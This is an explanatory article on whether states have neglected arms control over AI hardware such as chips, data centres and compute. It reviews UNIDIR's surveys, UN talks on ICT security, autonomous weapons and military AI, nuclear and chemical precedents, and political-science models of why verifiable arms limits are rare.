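# Arms control over the hardware and infrastructure behind AI and information technology

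## What enabling technologies are and where the claim of neglect comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) and information technology run on processors, the buildings that house them, and the networks and satellites that carry data between them. Under arms control, states would agree to limit this hardware, declare it or open it to inspection, as some have done with missiles and chemical plants. According to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), diplomats have paid more attention to what this hardware makes possible than to the hardware itself.

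UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN that depends on voluntary funding. In *Enabling Technologies and International Security* (2024), its researcher Wenting He credited intergovernmental processes with progress on the security of information and communications technology (ICT), the UN's heading for state behaviour in cyberspace, and on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. Wenting He wrote that the technologies driving both had received "comparatively less attention" and urgently needed more thorough examination.

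UNIDIR calls these enabling technologies. The survey defines them as technologies that "enable or drive innovation and the development of capabilities" in the other fields that the institute's Security and Technology Programme covers, namely cyber, AI and autonomy, and system integration. It sorts them into advanced materials, parts and components, processing and computing, and connectivity infrastructure.

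Under this definition, a microchip counts as "enabling" because UNIDIR studies the things it enables, and a programme with other interests would list different technologies. AI is listed among the things enabled, but it can also be an enabler, since Wenting He reports several cases in which it speeds up the design of new materials. Such a loose definition does no harm in a research programme, but a treaty would need a much tighter one, with named items and numbers.

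### Chips, data centres and compute

A chip usually starts as a wafer of silicon. Silicon is a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity better than glass and worse than metal. Engineers can control how well it conducts, which lets them build tiny switches called transistors. Packing more transistors onto a chip often makes it faster and more energy-efficient, so manufacturers keep shrinking them and label each generation in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. As He noted in the survey's 2023 edition, only two companies, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company and Samsung, could make 3-nanometre chips in September of that year. An AI chip is a processor designed to do many simple calculations at once, as AI models require.

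Data centres are buildings that house such chips in networked servers. The largest, called "hyperscale" facilities, draw more than 10 megawatts continuously, and some draw over 200, which ORF Middle East (2026) compares to the consumption of a medium-sized city. Each hyperscale facility holds tens of thousands of servers, along with cooling equipment and backup generators, and costs from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion.

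All this machinery supplies compute, or processing power. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, while total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as training a model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would perform 2.6 × 10^21 in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) if it never paused, and 10,000 such chips would perform 2.6 × 10^25. Real chips fall well short of full speed, so the true total would be lower. Running 5,000 chips for 60 days would give the same total. A limit on the speed of each chip therefore does not limit the size of a training run, because a developer can use more chips or run them for longer. Nor does a limit on training runs restrict how many chips a country owns.

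Most users of compute do not own the machines they use. A hospital might rent a cloud server to look for tumours in scans, and when the lease ends, an army might rent the same server to look for vehicles in drone footage. The hardware is unchanged, and much of the arithmetic is the same. Goods with both civilian and military uses are called dual-use, and a rented server is an extreme case because it can switch from one use to the other in minutes without being moved.

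### Arms control, non-proliferation and export control

Governments have several ways of restricting dangerous technology, and people often run them together.

In arms control, states agree to limit weapons or the things they need to make or use them. Each state accepts limits because the others do. For instance, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union both destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

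Non-proliferation aims to keep a weapon, or the means of making it, from spreading to states that lack it. It can rest on a treaty, but the obligations are usually unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all its other members to forgo nuclear weapons.

Under export controls, a government requires companies to obtain a licence before they sell certain goods abroad. It does not need the buying country's agreement, and it may act alone or with other supplier governments. Its purpose may be non-proliferation or staying ahead of a rival. A state that loses access to chips this way has promised nothing in return, so it does not have to accept inspections and can build its own chips if it is able to.

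Verification is how the parties to an agreement check on each other. Typically each side declares what it holds, the others test the declaration with satellites, sensors or inspectors, and governments decide whether a discrepancy amounts to a violation. Some agreements have no verification system. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a party.

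An inspector could estimate how much hardware a site has by counting servers or reading the electricity meter, but could not tell from either whether the hospital or the army was renting a server. Limits on how much compute a state possesses are therefore much easier to inspect than limits on what the state does with it.

### What the claim rests on

UNIDIR's claim changed between editions. The 2023 edition, which also came out in 2024, credited governments with progress on "the security implications of ICTs and AI". The 2024 edition replaced AI with autonomous weapons in that sentence.

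Autonomous weapons are only one military use of AI. The later wording no longer credits governments with addressing the others, such as software that recommends targets to a commander or sifts intelligence, or the general-purpose models that such tools can run on. But the 2024 introduction puts "such as" before its two examples, so Wenting He does not flatly deny progress elsewhere. There is no explanation of the change.

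The narrower claim is easier to test because ICT security and LAWS each have their own UN forum with a written record, while talks on AI in general take place in many venues. It is also less striking, because if governments have made progress on only one use of AI, then much of the rest of the field is neglected too, not just the chips it runs on.

The summary and introduction do not measure the gap in either edition. "Comparatively less" implies a comparison, which could be made by counting meeting days, negotiating mandates, resolutions or working papers, but Wenting He gives no such count there. The only authority cited in the passage is the UN Secretary-General's report on science and technology, which warns that new developments are outpacing the rules meant to manage them. That warning concerns the speed of change across all security-related science, so it does not show that enabling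 technologies have received less attention.

The claim may still be right, but it is the survey's premise. The chapters that follow describe technologies and their military uses rather than the history of negotiations, so a reader who doubts the claim has to check the diplomatic record.

### Who paid for the work

The premise is older than the survey. In November 2022, EU governments approved €1,234,011 for "Unlocking Innovation", a 24-month UNIDIR project, through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2320* (2022). The annex already contained the same four categories of enabling technologies and nearly the same definition. It linked the definition to the EU's existing policy on "key enabling technologies", a label from research and innovation policy. It also listed the UN talks on LAWS and on ICT security as work the project should complement and not duplicate,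 which may be the source of the pairing in the 2024 edition.

The Council gave several reasons for funding the project. The Secretary-General had warned that technology was outpacing governance, and the European Commission had argued that AI crosses borders so easily that only global solutions would last. The Union also wanted to help address the challenges that new technologies posed for "the multilateral disarmament and arms control system". One of the project's goals was to "reduce the knowledge gap" on the technical side of international security, and both editions of the survey are presented as a response to such a gap.

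So UNIDIR did not arrive at the claim by auditing what diplomats had done. The institute and its main funder for this project had agreed that knowledge was lacking before the survey began. That is an ordinary way to commission research, and it explains why the claim came without figures. (Seven European governments and Microsoft, itself a large seller of cloud computing, supported the wider programme at the time of the 2024 edition. The views in the survey are Wenting He's own.)

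The Council commissioned the project, at least on paper, to examine the hardware as a subject for arms control as well as to monitor trends. The monitoring produced the two compendiums. The project was also to include four studies of how the technologies affect security and four on how to govern them. The governance studies belonged to a workstream on "modernising arms control", which was to find out whether the traditional arms control "tool-box" could be adapted to enabling technologies and how it might work alongside industry standards and self-regulation. The plan also included an interactive map of the arms control and governance instruments that already apply.

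### From enabling technologies to the Watchtower

The 2022 decision called for two annual compendiums, and UNIDIR delivered both, the second on 23 December 2024. UNIDIR (2024) described the series as "annual". No third edition had appeared in UNIDIR's *Science and technology* listing by May 2026 or was among the newest items on its website in September 2026. The simplest explanation is that the grant had ended.

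On 17 March 2025 EU governments approved a new grant with a different plan, giving €1,671,615 over three years to the "Science and Technology Watchtower" (Council of the European Union, *Union support for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research project*, Decision 2025/529, 2025). The grant provides about €557,000 a year, compared with €617,000 for the earlier project, and has to fund a wider range of work.

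"Unlocking Innovation" started with technologies and examined their effects on security. The Watchtower starts with the existing categories of disarmament diplomacy, which are conventional, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and examines how new science affects each. It covers ICT only "as relevant". The Council gave AI, materials science, life sciences, robotics and autonomous systems as examples of what UNIDIR should monitor. The list is open-ended but does not mention chips or data centres. The plan provides for eight compendiums, arranged by disarmament area, but no successor to the workstream on modernising arms control.

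UNIDIR lists ICT as one of the Watchtower's three focus areas, but the three expert networks it is setting up cover conventional arms and ammunition, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. None of them obviously covers ICT hardware.

One such question came up when UNIDIR launched the project in New York on 27 October 2025. According to *UNIDIR launches ‘Science and Technology Watchtower’ project*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, asked the panel about "the physical footprint of AI", small nuclear reactors and the effect of geopolitics on science. The replies in the summary deal with national research priorities, oversight of reactors and the need to spot risks early. One panellist mentioned the energy that technology needs, but none discussed controlling computing hardware. Some of the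 discussion of AI was about how it could help inspectors. UNIDIR (2026), in its own account of the launch, described algorithms that could search satellite images for undeclared nuclear activity, but using AI to verify a nuclear treaty is a different problem from verifying a treaty about AI.

The Watchtower's work since then has followed this plan. In May 2026 it produced a primer on additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, of military equipment, which UNIDIR's *Security and Technology* listing presents as an issue of proliferation and of arms reaching unauthorized users. UNIDIR's *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026), a briefing in March, covered the jamming of drones and the innovation it prompts. UNIDIR's *Electronic Warfare and Innovations in Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2026) returned to that subject in October. In April the Watchtower brought diplomats together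 for UNIDIR's *Quantum technologies in the context of nuclear disarmament and arms control* (2026).

UNIDIR has also worked on neurotechnology, though apparently outside the Watchtower. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) do not thank the EU among the funders of *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, and the EU was only one of several sponsors of the conference announced in UNIDIR's *Peace and security in the age of neurotechnologies*.

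The closest continuation of the compendium's chapters on computing is a primer on quantum computing and AI in defence, by He (2026), in *Entangled Frontiers*, again with other funders. The institute returned to data centres because of an attack in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted cloud services across the region, as eTrade for all reported. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* called it the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres of this kind, and took it as evidence of how much AI-driven capabilities depend on compute. The commentary covers the consequences of attacking such buildings, including under the laws of war, but not whether states might agree to limit what goes inside them.

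## What governments have discussed at the United Nations and beside it

UNIDIR's claim is mostly correct. Governments at the UN have discussed the supply chains that chips pass through, undersea cables and satellites, and poorer countries' lack of computing power. They have treated this hardware as something to secure, protect or share. None of the UN's forums on ICT security, autonomous weapons or military AI has a mandate to negotiate limits on it.

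Even in the two fields that UNIDIR credits with progress, governments have produced voluntary norms and draft text but no treaty.

### ICT security

The General Assembly has had ICT security on its agenda since 1998. Six small groups of governmental experts studied it in turn, and four of them agreed on reports. In 2018 the Assembly also set up a working group open to every member state, which reported in 2021. Its successor adopted a final report in July 2025 after negotiations that Digital Watch described as intense in *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

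The Assembly endorsed that report in resolution 80/16 and so created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It covers threats, norms of state behaviour, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. According to UNODA, the 2026 calendar consisted of an organisational session on 30–31 March, a plenary on 20–24 July and meetings of two thematic groups on 7–11 December.

The forum inherited 11 agreed norms and eight confidence-building measures, by Christina Rupp's count in *From launch to delivery, the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (Binding Hook, 2026). Rupp judged that implementation had often lagged. One practical result of these agreements is a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident.

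States spent much of the Global Mechanism's first year on procedure. In March they elected a chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, but could not agree on an agenda. Iran and Russia wanted the agenda to refer to gaps in international law and to new binding obligations, but the European Union and others refused. López opened the July plenary with a compromise agenda for 2026 and 2027, which states adopted without objection, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

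López also reported that eight states had maintained their objections to some of the organisations seeking accreditation. Any state can object, and overriding an objection requires consensus. The rule covers businesses as well as campaigners, so one government could keep a chip designer or a cloud company out of the plenary.

Hardware comes up in these talks mainly through one of the 11 norms that the 2015 expert group drafted. Under it, states should take "reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain" so that buyers can trust ICT products. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions. A hidden function might be a circuit that lets an outsider switch off a device or copy its data.

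The norm covers AI chips as well as office routers, so it is an exception to UNIDIR's claim. But it is voluntary and has no inspections. It concerns whether hardware is trustworthy rather than how much of it a state has, so a government could buy a million AI chips and comply fully, provided that nobody had tampered with them.

The norm could even hinder some arms control proposals. Engineers have suggested building functions into chips that report or limit how their owners use them. Such a function would not be hidden if the seller told the buyer about it and both governments had agreed to it. But if one government required it unilaterally and kept the details secret, the buyer could reasonably complain that the norm had been broken.

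The subject may come up again. In March, states proposed topics for the thematic group on ICT challenges. According to Rupp's list, many suggested ransomware and critical infrastructure, and China suggested data and supply chain security. In July, the Russian delegation pressed for binding agreements, according to NAIIS, a Russian association for information security. The association told an informal meeting before the plenary that new obligations could help protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious hardware.

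That is about as close as anyone in this forum has come to proposing binding rules on the hardware, and the rules would address tampering. The idea has stalled over a much older disagreement, because the European Union and other Western governments oppose new binding obligations on ICT security in general.

### Cables and satellites

States have also discussed hardware as a target. The working group that finished in 2025 considered threats to cross-border infrastructure, including undersea cables and communication networks in orbit, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in *Current developments in science and technology* (2025). Under other norms from 2015, states should not damage critical infrastructure by cyber means and should protect their own.

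Governments have had a treaty on submarine telegraph cables since 1884. It requires its parties to punish anyone who breaks a cable deliberately or through negligence, but it does not restrict the actions of states at war.

Satellites have received far more attention than chips. UNIDIR counts connectivity infrastructure among its enabling technologies. According to the United Nations science report of 2025, the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, has had the prevention of a space arms race on its agenda since 1982. In resolution 77/41, the General Assembly called on all states to commit not to test ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites. A working group on the wider subject of preventing a space arms race has a mandate from 2024 to 2028.

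UNIDIR's claim is too broad if it covers everything in the survey. But the space talks are about weapons that could hit satellites and weapons that states might place in orbit, and nobody in them is proposing limits on how many communications satellites a country owns. Nor is anyone proposing such limits in the discussions of cables, which aim to keep the hardware working.

The claim fits quantum technologies better. Guterres wrote in the same report that no intergovernmental process was dedicated to their security effects, although states had raised quantum computing in the ICT talks.

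### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. According to the CCW's *Final report* (2025), states extended the group's mandate in November 2023 and tasked it with formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding.

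The group met for ten days in 2025 and worked through a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, describes the draft's five parts: what counts as such a weapon, how the laws of war apply, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. None of these headings concerns components.

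States have spent much of the time debating how to define an autonomous weapon by what it does. They discussed three functions: identifying possible targets, selecting one and engaging it. India, Japan and Singapore, among others, wanted a system to count only if it performs all three, because they feared that a looser definition would cover guided missiles. Most other states thought that selection already includes identification.

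Whichever side's definition is adopted, a weapon's processor will not determine whether the weapon is covered. A drone whose operator picks each target and a drone that picks its own could carry the same chip and differ only in software. A treaty built on these definitions would therefore not restrict the chip.

Support for a new instrument is broad but excludes some of the most important states. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to urge the group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had supported the previous year's resolution, voted against, as did Russia and Israel. China abstained. About 163 states were in favour when the Assembly returned to the subject in 2026.

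The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript in which the chair of the following meeting congratulated the group. States agreed on a set of elements for a treaty or something weaker, though the headline of Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) could give the impression that they had agreed on a treaty itself.

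A review conference of the CCW then had to decide what to do with the elements. Reports differ on whether it ended on 20 or 21 November. States did not agree to open negotiations on a new protocol. The group is to keep drafting until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the document should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

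News organisations presented the outcome differently. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) led with progress towards an agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised what American and Russian opposition had prevented. Both accounts are fair, because the group's reported task has advanced from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself, but the group works by consensus, so any member that dislikes the text in 2028 can still block it.

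### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

The UN took up other military uses of AI much later. In the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology* (2024), Guterres wrote that there was still no UN process addressing the responsible use of military AI over its life cycle. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked him to collect views on military AI outside autonomous weapons.

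He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons had drawn replies from 73 states a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues took the difference as a sign that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. That is plausible, but governments may also have been tired of answering such requests.

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025, A/80/78) records that states called for an approach based on the applications and use of AI, "rather than on the technology itself". If that is what governments want, they have left chips out of their talks at least partly on purpose.

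It is unclear from the passage how many states held this view, which appears in a list that also includes precaution and attention to the whole life cycle of AI, from design to disposal. A government could support both and still conclude that the life cycle starts with the hardware. Several states also worried about the spread of AI capabilities. Someone pointed out that no multilateral framework controls the proliferation of weapons that contain them, but this concern was also about the weapons.

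In his own conclusions, Guterres warned that AI is easily repurposed and that the line between civilian and military applications is blurring. He recommended that states set up a dedicated process on military AI but did not recommend any limits on equipment.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and decided to hold a three-day informal exchange in Geneva. Under the mandate, which UNODA reproduces, participants were to share perspectives on the Secretary-General's report, and a factual summary was to go to the Assembly's disarmament committee.

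At the exchange on 15–17 June 2026, participants discussed software that identifies targets, software that recommends actions to commanders, and the danger that faster decisions would lead to escalation or civilian deaths (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The United States did not attend, and Russia's representative opposed any binding measures. Most participants wanted more meetings, but they did not agree on what the meetings should achieve.

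Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, three lawyers and campaigners, give the most direct evidence about hardware at this meeting in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*. They wrote that private companies supply the computing infrastructure, cloud services and specialised hardware behind military AI, yet had only a marginal place in the official sessions. Most of the large technology companies in the business did not take an active part. The subject got more attention at side events, including one that Privacy International, where two of the three work, helped organise.

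The complaint from Joris and colleagues only partly overlaps with UNIDIR's. They want governments to hold suppliers responsible for human rights, for example through procurement rules, which a state could do without accepting a limit on its own compute. Still, they followed the sessions closely and had a reason to notice any discussion of suppliers, so their account is decent evidence that there was little.

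The Security Council has also discussed AI. The United Kingdom convened a formal meeting in 2023, and the United States convened another in 2024. South Korea convened an open debate in September 2025 that was not meant to produce a decision. The Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can bind all member states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and those five include the two countries with the most compute.

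### Summits and declarations outside the UN

Some governments have preferred smaller venues than the United Nations. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produced a Call to Action in 2023 and a Blueprint for Action in 2024. Spain hosted the third summit in February 2026, after it was postponed from September 2025. On the day it closed, Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 participating countries had signed its declaration, and that the United States and China had not. Other counts vary by source and date.

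These documents and the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023 are voluntary and deal with how armed forces should develop and use AI. Some states told Guterres that such initiatives were useful but risked fragmenting the subject, or that they left out the views of countries not involved.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, covers AI more generally. Six countries and ten companies signed it. They promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limit on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls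 for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could cover hardware, but it does not exist yet.

### Compute as something to share

The UN discusses compute mostly in meetings on civilian AI. It keeps the governance of civilian and military AI clearly separate, according to Bruun and colleagues. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and restricted both to non-military uses.

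In civilian discussions, the main worry about compute is that most countries have too little. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments pledged to help developing countries build high-performance computing capacity. In the United Nations science report of 2025, Guterres listed computing power among the technical foundations that countries need to close technological divides. Participants at the Global Dialogue's meeting in July 2026 again discussed compute as a question of access.

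Diplomats who discuss military risks have no mandate to deal with the civilian data centres where most compute is, while those who discuss civilian compute are trying to spread it more widely. A treaty that limited compute would have to satisfy both groups, for instance by applying only above a threshold high enough to leave nearly every developing country free to build data centres.

### Supply as a grievance

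A third group of references to hardware consists of complaints about trade. In January 2015 China, Russia and four Central Asian states sent the Assembly a draft code of conduct for information security. Under the draft, states would secure their ICT supply chains so that others could not exploit a dominant position in resources, core technologies or equipment. Supply-chain security in this sense means protection from the supplier's government as well as from hackers.

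China later took a broader version of the complaint to the Assembly's disarmament committee. In resolution 76/234 of December 2021, the Assembly expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports of materials, equipment and technology for peaceful use in developing countries. The United States and most of its allies opposed the resolution. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China objected to "disrupting the global AI supply chain" through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures.

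The same complaint appears in the United Nations report on military AI. Its summary of states' views stresses the importance of avoiding "discriminatory export control" but does not attribute the phrase to any particular state.

These texts count against a simple version of the neglect claim. Governments have argued about access to computing hardware in disarmament settings for more than ten years. But the countries complaining want fewer restrictions, and none of the texts offers the mutual limits that would make it arms control. (China and the United States have also held bilateral talks on AI, outside these forums.)

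### Searching the texts

A word search gives a rough check on all this. The two most useful texts to search are the Secretary-General's reports of June and July 2025, because the first summarises states' views on military AI and the second surveys technology and security broadly. The table covers the main text of the first report, without the annexed submissions, and all of the second, including footnotes.

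| Term | Military AI report | Science and technology report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip or semiconductor | None | One, in the name of a scientific journal |
| Compute or computing | None | Mostly cloud and quantum computing; once, computing power as a capacity that countries need |
| Cloud | None | A useful service for armed forces and others, and a target for attackers |
| Data centre | None | None |
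| Supply chain | None | One, about 3D printing |
| Export control | One, against "discriminatory" controls | Two, about 3D printing and about biological agents designed with AI |

Guterres's survey of technology and international security does not mention semiconductors, although it was written during a dispute over AI chips. Its section on computing describes the risks of quantum computers that could break encryption and of attacks on cloud systems. The intergovernmental processes it lists for digital technologies all concern ICT security.

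He had addressed the hardware a little more directly the year before, in the United Nations science report of 2024. There he noted the scale of the "computational resources" behind generative AI and mentioned possible weaknesses in the supply chain for 5G mobile networks. He also discussed the misuse of AI models and the security of the networks, but did not suggest controls on the equipment.

Guterres warned that 3D printing makes supply chains and export controls harder to monitor, because people can print parts rather than buy them, and that printed automatic firearms are becoming more common. The Assembly has set up an open-ended technical expert group on new ways of making small arms, with a first meeting in 2026. This general-purpose manufacturing technology got its own experts apparently because it fitted into an existing programme against the illicit arms trade, whereas there is no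 such programme for AI chips.

A search like this misses paraphrases. The technical risks of military AI that states listed include "excessive reliance on external providers", which could well refer to cloud companies, and excessive energy consumption, which is largely a matter of data centres. The main text of the military AI report also takes up only 11 of its 151 pages, and most of the rest consists of the submissions it summarises, so the main text could have left out a government's remarks on chips.

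Both 2025 reports also predate the Iranian drone attacks on commercial data centres in March 2026, and a survey written after those attacks would probably include the term. When she opened the July 2026 plenary, the chair of the Global Mechanism already expected states to raise interruptions in digital supply chains, although again as a threat to be managed.

In two long documents meant to inform disarmament diplomacy, the search found no proposal that states jointly limit chips, compute or data centres. A term's absence does not prove that governments consider the subject unimportant, because drafters of consensus texts often leave out what their members disagree about. Export controls on chips are among the most contested issues between the United States and China, which may be why they barely appear.

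Meeting days are another rough measure. The Global Mechanism's 2026 calendar had 12 meeting days. In 2025 states spent ten days on autonomous weapons in the expert group and two more in consultations in New York. Three days of meetings in June 2026 covered military AI in general. None of the UN calendars and mandates described here sets aside a day for arms control over computing hardware, though delegates could raise it under other headings.

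By this measure "comparatively less attention" is accurate, and for chips and data centres it may be an understatement. Guterres reached a related conclusion in 2025, writing that states had considered specific technologies in many forums but had not given "the same level of attention" to how technologies combine. He recommended that they find places to discuss this. His judgment is not wholly independent of UNIDIR's, since he cited several of its publications, including both editions of Wenting He's survey, but he described a wider gap. An AI weapon depends on chips, networks, data and software together, and states currently discuss each of these in a different meeting or not at all.

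## Why hardware has drawn less negotiation

Governments have rarely explained why they leave chips and data centres out of arms control, so any explanation relies on research on other technologies and some guesswork. Perhaps nobody can tell military computing from civilian computing, or perhaps inspections would reveal too many secrets. The existing forums may be designed for weapons and their effects, or their consensus rules may keep new subjects out. States that supply chips may prefer to license them unilaterally, while states that lack chips want more of them. Private companies also own most of the hardware, which may be another reason.

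Governments controlled the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons despite facing many of these obstacles, so the ones they overcame there cannot by themselves explain why they have negotiated so little over chips. Two cases cannot prove much more than that.

### Two ingredients that governments already control

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Some of the plants that serve civilian power stations can also make these materials. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons may run such plants if they declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. Much of this checking consists of comparing a plant's records with what inspectors weigh and sample. Inspectors also leave seals and cameras at the plant. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, is 8 kilograms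 of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons for its members and sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances such as sarin that have almost no civilian use. A state may keep at most a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 includes weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers substances that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War that is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and inspectors can visit the larger ones.

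Neither case is a perfect precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that states will let inspectors monitor a weapon's ingredients, but it does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, so it does not show that the leading rivals will limit those ingredients between themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds rivals equally, but chemical weapons had only a narrow military role by 1993, so its members gave up less than they would by limiting AI chips.

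### Telling military uses from civilian ones

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that "dual-use" is too broad a label, because almost every military technology has some civilian counterpart. They separate two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

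A treaty needs closer monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, but monitoring exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe expect the worst prospects for arms control where both problems occur together, which they call a "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships and aircraft: limits with few or restricted inspections |
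| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: hardly any limits |

The study tested this on 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, which made 29 episodes in all. Five fell in the dead zone, and the only real agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Rockets are a useful case because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed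 on limits. Satellite surveillance had also improved, and the Soviet arsenal had caught up, so distinguishability was not the only change. But Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets themselves.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone, and rented cloud servers seem to belong there too. The boundary between civilian and military technology is also getting harder to see. *The Militarization of Technology* (2025), written by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how arms manufacturers since the 1990s have increasingly taken technology from civilian companies, including chips, cloud computing and AI. Some products are now dual-use "by design". Governments encourage this borrowing. China made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy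 in 2014, the Pentagon has pursued its own version since 1994, and the European Commission proposed in July 2025 to open its main research programme to dual-use projects.

Bromley and Maletta studied facial recognition, which unlocks phones and helps police search crowds. They found that states are often unwilling to put export controls on technology used in ordinary commercial products. States would probably be at least as reluctant to accept a treaty, which would also restrict their own industry.

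One problem with applying the dead zone to chips is that a treaty could limit how many AI chips a state has for any purpose, so nobody would need to distinguish military from civilian use. Such a treaty would also limit civilian AI, but AI chips are at least a fairly separate category of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

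The other problem is that Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their test. They studied only weapons and the platforms that carry them, and excluded components, communications and other technologies that merely improve weapons. They noted that most of the excluded technologies would count as both indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no agreement limits them. Including these technologies would have made the theory look better, but Vaynman and Volpe thought states had little to gain from mutual restraint on them.

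That competing explanation is probably the better one for most of the history of computing. A government has no reason to negotiate over a rival's computers, however easy they are to inspect, unless it thinks both sides would be safer with fewer of them.

### What inspectors would learn

Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both save money by agreeing on the balance of power they would have reached anyway. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely do this because inspectors checking for cheating would also see other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

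Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. The first state will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves the two sides, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding rather than being punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from ending the deal, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

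With invented numbers, let S be 10, G be 50, k be 1 and λ be 0.1, and ignore δ. The expected profit from cheating is then 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), so monitors have to catch at least a third of attempts for the loss to match the profit. If arming is twice as likely to succeed in the same time, the profit rises to 9 and monitors have to catch 87.5 per cent of attempts.

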